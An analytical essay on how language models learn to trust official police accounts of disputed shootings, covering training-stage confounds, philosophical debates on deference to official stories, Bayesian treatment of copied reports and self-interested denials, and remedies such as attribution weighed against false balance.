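Researchers can compare a model's answers in two languages without access to its training data, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese and English. A difference may reflect the training text in each language, but post-training can also differ between languages, and this is the main confound. Similar answers don't rule out an effect of the data, because the effects of post-training can carry over between languages. Ceron and colleagues cite a study in which steering a model's politics in one language also shifted its opinions in others.

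The system prompt is the easiest influence to isolate. An auditor asks the same questions with the prompt, without it and with a different one, and any difference beyond random variation is the prompt's effect. When xAI edited a few lines of Grok's prompt, Grok's answers changed within days. Any tendency that remains without a prompt comes from pretraining and post-training, which this method can't separate.

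A prompt's effect also depends on the model. In Tice and colleagues' tests, telling Llama 2 7B that it was a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" cut its rate of bad actions from 44.1% to 18.8%. The same sentence lowered OLMo 3 7B's rate only from 15.2% to 13.3%. An instruction to be fair to both sides might likewise change one chatbot's account of a shooting much more than another's.

A consumer app may add filters on top of the model that an auditor can't switch off. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters in DeepSeek's official app that interrupt or overwrite the R1 model's answers on politically sensitive topics. Researchers can avoid those filters by running R1 elsewhere, as the Oversight Board did, but they can't do this with closed models.

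### Where data ends and tuning begins

All these methods treat data and tuning as separate causes, but developers also choose training data deliberately. They decide which websites to crawl, which filter to apply and how many times to repeat Wikipedia, even if nobody making those decisions thinks about police shootings. Tice and colleagues had other language models write nearly 15 million documents, which they added to pretraining specifically to change how the finished models behave. A company could do the same with documents in which a careful assistant attributes every police claim. If its model learned that habit, the habit would be a data prior, because it came from pretraining text, but the company would have put it there on purpose.

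Post-training can also change a model in ways nobody intended. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on harmless-looking material about economics or music that had a left-wing slant. The model's answers then shifted on gun policy and sexual harassment, which the material didn't cover. Similarly, a developer who added well-written news summaries to improve a chatbot's style might change how it treats official sources.

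Language models write much of the text used in post-training. The preference data for OLMo's Think model, for instance, pairs the output of a strong model with that of a weak one. Suppose a teacher model learned from newspapers to give the police account first, and a developer trains a second model on its answers. The second model's base version might not have this habit, so someone comparing it with the tuned version would attribute the habit to tuning, even though it began in the teacher's pretraining data and nobody chose it.

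When a tendency entered the model and whether anyone intended it are better treated as separate questions. Experiments can often answer the first, but evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as written policies, instructions to the people who rate answers, or the developers' testimony.

### What outsiders can learn about closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the base versions of their leading models or the text they trained on, so outsiders can't use most of these methods on them. Outsiders can still vary the wording, the language and, through developer APIs, the system prompt. Vo and colleagues gave their requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found strong preferences on 77.7% and 54.5% of the requests, respectively. Most of these preferences were shallow, and the researchers couldn't trace them to a stage of training.

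It is also very hard to find out whether a closed model was trained on a particular document. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an unusually favourable test, using two versions of OLMo 2, only one of which was trained on certain documents. When set to wrongly flag no more than 1% of documents the model wasn't trained on, the test detected only about 4% of those that appeared once in its training data. About nine-tenths of the measurable effect of training on a document survived post-training, so post-training doesn't explain the low detection rate. The effect grew with the number of copies, so an outsider is more likely to detect a police statement that dozens of newspapers reprinted than one witness's blog.

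Invented incidents, like the fictional subjects in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, let researchers test a closed model without knowing how it was trained. If they give the model two equally supported accounts and it keeps preferring the police one, the preference must be a general tendency. Outsiders still couldn't tell whether the model acquired that tendency in pretraining or afterwards.

The companies could tell the two effects apart without revealing any training data. They keep the base version of each model and could save later versions during post-training. They could then test each version on the same disputed incidents and publish how often its answers presented the official account as fact.

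## When trusting the official account is justified

Even if a company published how often its model presents the official account as fact, readers would still have to judge whether that was too often, which depends on how strong official statements are as evidence.

### What officials know and what they have at stake

One reason to trust an official account is that officials can get evidence that most people who post about an incident haven't seen. Police can close off the scene, question the officers involved and watch body-camera footage before anyone else does, and a coroner can examine the body. Officials also have legal duties to keep records and give evidence, and they can lose their jobs or go to prison for lying, so they risk more than most people who post about the incident.

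The penalties for lying are real, but they don't always work, because they deter only people who expect to be caught. Reason's *A federal indictment charges an ICE officer with lying about a shooting* (2026) covers a case in which Homeland Security had defended the officer. An indictment is only an accusation, but Reason reports that the department accepted the officer's story even though video and physical evidence immediately contradicted it.

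False official accounts are harder to catch when the agency under suspicion controls the evidence. ProPublica examined all 101 killings by American police in June 2022 that it knew of. Body-camera video existed in at least 79 of them, but more than a year later the authorities or the families had released it in only 33. Sometimes there is no body-camera video to release. CBS News' *Every ICE arrest team will now have an agent* reports that Homeland Security promised a camera for each team after agents without cameras shot two people dead.

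Early statements can also be wrong without anyone lying. John Elder had not watched the footage when he wrote the first statement on George Floyd's death. According to the Star-Advertiser's *Video evidence increasingly disproves police narratives* (2020), he had not visited the scene either, though he normally did after a major incident. His department had better access to the evidence than anyone else, but he had seen almost none of it.

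### The dispute over official stories

Philosophers have mostly approached this subject through conspiracy theories. *Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999) defines these as explanations of an event by the secret actions of a small group. Keeley concluded that no test can identify the unwarranted ones without examining the evidence for each. The true accounts of Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair shared the typical features of unwarranted theories: they contradicted an official account, alleged bad intentions and connected events that seemed unrelated.

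Conspiracy theorists rely heavily on what Keeley calls "errant data", facts that the official account leaves unexplained or that seem to contradict it. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, for example, Timothy McVeigh drove away in a car without licence plates, which seems too careless for a man who had planned a mass murder. Keeley replies that even the best account won't fit all the data, because some of the data are false. He also rejects the common complaint that conspiracy theories are impossible to disprove. Richard Nixon's staff obstructed investigators, so someone who suspected the staff had good reason to discount some of the evidence of their innocence.

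Keeley thinks the main weakness of a bad conspiracy theory is that it requires more and more distrust. If the federal firearms agency had covered up its own part in the bombing, the FBI and the press should have found out. When they report nothing, the theorist has to accuse them as well.

This test is useful for ordinary disputes too. The account of the passer-by in Port Ellery who says the car was standing still requires only a few officers to be lying or mistaken, so it isn't a conspiracy theory. But if outside investigators, a laboratory and a newspaper's own analysis of a video all found that the car had moved, she could be right only if all of them were wrong. The test can also count against officials. By the end of Derek Chauvin's trial, anyone who still believed the official account of a "medical incident" had to reject the video, the medical examiner and the jury.

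In *Radically Socialized Knowledge and Conspiracy Theories*, Levy (2007) argued that it is almost never rational to accept a conspiracy theory that conflicts with the account of the relevant "epistemic authorities", roughly the people society recognises as experts on the question. He reasoned that people gain most knowledge by working with others, so someone who breaks with that community loses the means to investigate anything properly, including the theory itself.

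Coady (2007) took nearly the opposite view, concluding that on the best definitions, conspiracy theorists don't deserve their reputation for irrationality. If we choose a definition that makes them irrational, Coady argued, the opposite kind of irrationality is more worrying. Coady accepted that official stories might deserve almost automatic belief in an ideal society, but doubted that any such society has ever existed.

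In *Expertise and conspiracy theories*, Dentith (2018) objects that Levy's argument conflates being in authority with being an expert. An account becomes official when an influential institution endorses it, and the institution may do so for political reasons. In the 1930s the Soviet government insisted that the Moscow Trials were fair and called the Dewey Commission's contrary findings disinformation. After Stalin's death in 1953, the government admitted that the verdicts had been fixed.

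Levy's later rule partly meets this objection. As Hayward (2023) reports in *The Applied Epistemology of Official Stories*, Levy now recommends deferring to an institution only when the other institutions of civil society accept its claim to authority. Courts and newspapers accept that a force like the Port Ellery police knows when a call came in and which officers answered it, but many places send outside investigators to police shootings because they don't want a force to judge its own officers. So even one of the strongest philosophical defences of deference gives little support to a chatbot that repeats a police press release about police conduct as fact. It gives much more support to trusting a court or an independent inquiry.

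Hayward still thinks the rule is too trusting. People accept the great majority of official statements, so when a large group challenges one, it may have noticed something wrong. Hayward therefore recommends "critical receptiveness" instead of deference. It is reasonable to look harder at a challenged account, but the challenge itself is weak evidence of a fault, because people also challenge official accounts when an event was shocking or when the account blames their own side.

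Another objection is that Levy's view makes deference too easy to justify. Simpson and Handfield (2025) point out in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism* that, on this view, a person would be rational to believe whatever a favourite preacher or podcaster says if the person's community treats the speaker as an authority. A version of this problem applies to language models, since a model's training text is the only community it has. By the same reasoning, the Llama model that read thousands of scripted articles would have been rational to call China a democracy.

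Barker defends the milder position that, other things being equal, it is irrational to believe a conspiracy theory that credible authorities reject. Their rejection is evidence against the theory, but other evidence can outweigh it. If so, how much an official statement should count depends on who made it and what else is known.

### How much a statement should count

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He compared the layperson to a juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror can't check what happened, but can check whether each witness was there and could see. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence about the experts themselves. The second column of this table applies these five kinds to the invented shooting.

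| Kind of evidence | What to look for in Port Ellery |
|---|---|
| The arguments on each side | Whether the police answer the passers-by or ignore them |
| Agreement from others | Whether anyone else reached the same conclusion independently |
| Credentials and outside assessments | Whether an outside investigator supports the police reconstruction |
| Interests and biases | Who would face blame if the car was standing still |
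| Track record | How the department's earlier statements compared with later findings |

Goldman suggests that a source's track record may be the best guide to whether to trust it. A layperson can't check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse until the day comes. Similarly, nobody outside the department can check what the police say about footage until they release it.

#### Copies add nothing

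Agreement is the easiest of the five to misjudge. Probability theory gives a simple rule for updating a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose the odds that the car was moving start at 1 to 1, and the police are four times likelier to say so if it was than if it wasn't. After their statement the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. Now ten news outlets copy the statement. Goldman shows that a copy has its own likelihood ratio:

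P(outlet reports the claim if the police made it and it is true) / P(outlet reports the claim if the police made it and it is false)

An outlet that prints every police statement has a ratio of 1/1, so its report doesn't change the odds. The same is true of an outlet that prints only 40% of police statements, as long as it is equally likely to print true and false ones. The odds stay at 4 to 1 after all ten reports. A reader who mistook the reports for ten independent findings would multiply by 4 ten times and reach odds of 1,048,576 to 1.

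The mistake matters most when better evidence arrives. Suppose a video emerges that is 20 times more likely to exist if the car was standing still than if it was moving.

| | Copies counted once | Copies counted as independent |
|---|---|---|
| After ten reports | 4 to 1 (80%) | About 1,000,000 to 1 |
| After the video | 1 to 5 (17%) | About 52,000 to 1 |

The first reader now thinks the police were probably wrong, while the second is still almost certain they were right. A model that responds to repetition, as most did in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, risks making the second reader's mistake. The same calculation applies to rumours, which Goldman uses as an example. A thousand people who share the passer-by's post add no evidence unless some of them saw the car or checked her story.

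Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's proof of the principle behind this result depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the principle is not true in general, which matters for how we should treat rumours. Copying can carry information if the people who copy are selective. Suppose that an outlet reprints 90% of true police statements but only 60% of false ones, because its editors sometimes notice problems. Its report then has a ratio of 1.5 and raises the odds from 4 to 1 up to 6 to 1. If all ten outlets checked that carefully and independently, the odds would reach about 231 to 1. That is still thousands of times smaller than a million to one, and newsrooms that rewrite a press release within minutes probably don't check it so well.

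#### Self-interest weakens a denial

A statement is strong evidence only if its author would have been unlikely to make it if it were false. Suppose a police force denies fault in 95% of the cases where it is blameless and in 80% of the cases where it isn't. The ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so a denial raises a 50% chance that the force is blameless to only about 54%. To reach the ratio of 4 used above, the force would have to deny fault in only about 24% of the cases where it was to blame.

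An admission from the same force would be much more informative. It admits fault in 5% of the cases where it is blameless and 20% of those where it isn't, so an admission lowers the chance that it is blameless from 50% to 20%. A chatbot should therefore trust some sentences in a press release more than others. The police have little reason to misstate the street or the time of a shooting, but an obvious reason to say that the driver attacked first.

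Goldman illustrates self-interest with a 1999 comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have funded research on more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole difference. Still, if a reader knows only that a company-funded study praised a drug, that praise is weaker evidence than it appears.

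The police may still be right in most cases. If they are blameless in 90% of similar cases, the same denial raises the probability that they are blameless in this one from 90% to about 91%. Nearly all of the reader's confidence then comes from the 90%, so it matters a great deal how often police accounts turn out to be true.

### How often first accounts fail

The available counts of unreliable police statements mostly draw on cases already known to be unreliable. *Police reports systematically lie* (2023), a blog post, quotes a Washington Post analysis of seven high-profile deaths between 2015 and 2023. In each case, the first police account was misleading, incomplete or wrong. The incident report on Breonna Taylor listed her injuries as "none", although officers had shot her several times. But these deaths became famous partly because the first accounts were discredited.

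A Guardian review, quoted in the blog post *More on police lies* (2021), found at least a dozen misleading first statements about killings by Californian police over five years. This shows that the problem is not confined to a few famous cases, but a dozen among 50 killings would be a much higher rate than a dozen among 800. The New York Times found that the evidence often contradicted officers' accounts of killing unarmed drivers, the kind of case invented for Port Ellery. That is a reason for particular caution when police say a driver threatened them, though "often" doesn't specify how high the rate is.

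NCJA's *Police lying despite video evidence called incredibly common* cites criminologist Philip Stinson's data on more than 16,500 criminal cases against American officers arrested between 2005 and 2018. About 6.2% of the cases involved false reports or statements. Because the data cover only arrested officers, this figure doesn't measure the share of police statements that are false. Stinson adds that it leaves out officers who are known to have lied but were never charged for it.

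The authorities usually influence which body-camera footage the public sees, so it may be a less fair test of their accounts than it seems. ProPublica examined 101 deaths, and video was released in 33 of them. If that video contradicted the police in 11 cases, their error rate across all 101 could be anywhere from 11%, if they told the truth in the other 68, to 78%, if they were wrong in all 68. Even a perfect study of the public footage couldn't narrow that range without some assumption about why the rest stayed private. Departments may quickly release footage that clears their officers and fight over the rest, or a court may force out the most damaging recordings.

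The evidence on rival accounts is thinner still. Some fail, as the claim that Michael Brown was surrendering did under federal investigation, but a published rate for viral counter-accounts of police shootings is hard to find. Any such rate would have selection problems of its own:

- Fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading and look doubtful, so their archives contain a high share of false ones.
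- Many accurate witnesses never reach a large audience.
- People stop calling a counter-account a rumour once it turns out to be true. The bystander's video of George Floyd began as a challenge to the police version and is now part of the accepted record.

The claim that officials are right more often than rumour is plausible but unmeasured for contested events. It is easy to defend if one counts every official statement. Suppose a police force issues 1,000 statements, of which 990 are undisputed and true, and half of the other ten are false. The force is then right in 99.5% of all its statements but only 50% of the disputed ones. A chatbot that learned to trust the force from its routine announcements would trust it far too much in a dispute.

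Researchers could avoid some of these problems by checking every case in a defined group. ABC News' *Federal immigration agents have shot at least 21 people* (2026) covers Donald Trump's second term and reports that eight of the shootings were fatal. Researchers could compare the first official statement on each of the 21 shootings with later evidence. With only 21 cases, though, a measured error rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way. An institution's habits can also change. Gainor and Choi (2026) report in *DHS was quick to defend fatal ICE shootings in January* that Homeland Security's statements appeared to be changing by July, so a rate measured in one half of the year might not hold for the other.

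### Remedies and the risk of false balance

A chatbot can do several things to keep an official statement from counting for more than it should. It can attribute the claim, give its date, say who had access to what evidence, trace copies to their origin and search for later findings. An answer about Port Ellery that did all five might look like this:

> Invented answer D: A Port Ellery police officer shot and killed a 34-year-old driver on 3 March. In a statement that day, the police said he had driven at two officers. The department has the officers' video but has not released it. Six of the eight news reports repeat the police statement and add no other source. Two passers-by separately told the local paper that the car was standing still. A search on 10 June returned no published findings from the investigation.

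Attribution is the easiest of these measures, but it doesn't show how reliable the claim is. The date helps more, because a reader in June can see that the police spoke within hours. Stating who had access to what evidence would also have helped with Elder's statement, since "a spokesman who had not seen the video said" conveys its reliability much better than "police said". But a press release rarely states what its author had seen. A model that guessed would be inventing evidence, so its answer should note that this is unknown.

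Tracing copies corrects the largest error in the arithmetic. Software can find shared wording, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state news, but a shared source is harder to detect when reporters reword a release or phone the same spokesman. A model could also make the opposite mistake and discard real evidence by treating two articles as copies when each reporter had found a different witness who saw the car move.

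Searching for later findings matters most when a dispute is old enough for an inquiry to have finished. A model still has to check who produced the finding, since a later internal review may repeat the department's first account. Faster disclosure by the authorities would help more than any change to a chatbot. WHYY's *Evidence in Chauvin case contradicted first police statement* describes how officials in Columbus, Ohio, released video within hours of an officer killing 16-year-old Ma'Khia Bryant. The video showed Bryant, holding a knife, charging at two people. Early footage can support or contradict the police, and either way people have less time to form beliefs from statements alone.

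Tests of these measures on contested events are hard to find. In the closest work, Schuster and colleagues used training to make one small model much less sensitive to repeated claims, but that model never had to work out whether two differently worded reports came from the same press release. A proper test would give a chatbot a set of settled disputes, including some in which the police were right, apply one measure at a time, and check whether its answers moved towards what the evidence supported.

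Measures of this kind can also produce *false balance*, presenting two accounts as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. Ortu and colleagues found this fault in many of the answers where models failed to match the scholarly account of history. A chatbot that always attributed claims with "police say" and "witnesses say" would avoid asserting false police claims, but it would also describe settled questions as open. This would be a serious error on the Holocaust, whose denial Keeley uses as an example of a theory that requires almost limitless distrust. Counting each account's supporters doesn't solve the problem because, as Goldman points out, a small group of independent and reliable sources can outweigh a large group that follows one leader.

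How firmly a model states a claim should instead depend on how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose that stating a false claim as fact does nine times as much harm as needlessly hedging a true one. A model should then state a claim as fact only when it is more than 90% likely to be true. The number nine is a judgement, and a developer might choose a higher one for accusations of murder. With the police statement alone, the chance that the car was moving is at most 80% in the examples above, so the model should attribute the claim to the police. After the video, the chance that the car was standing still is 83%, and the model should say that the video appears to contradict the police. Independent evidence from tyre marks that is four times as likely if the car was standing still would raise that chance to about 95%. The model should then state that the car was standing still and mention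 the police version only as the department's initial account.
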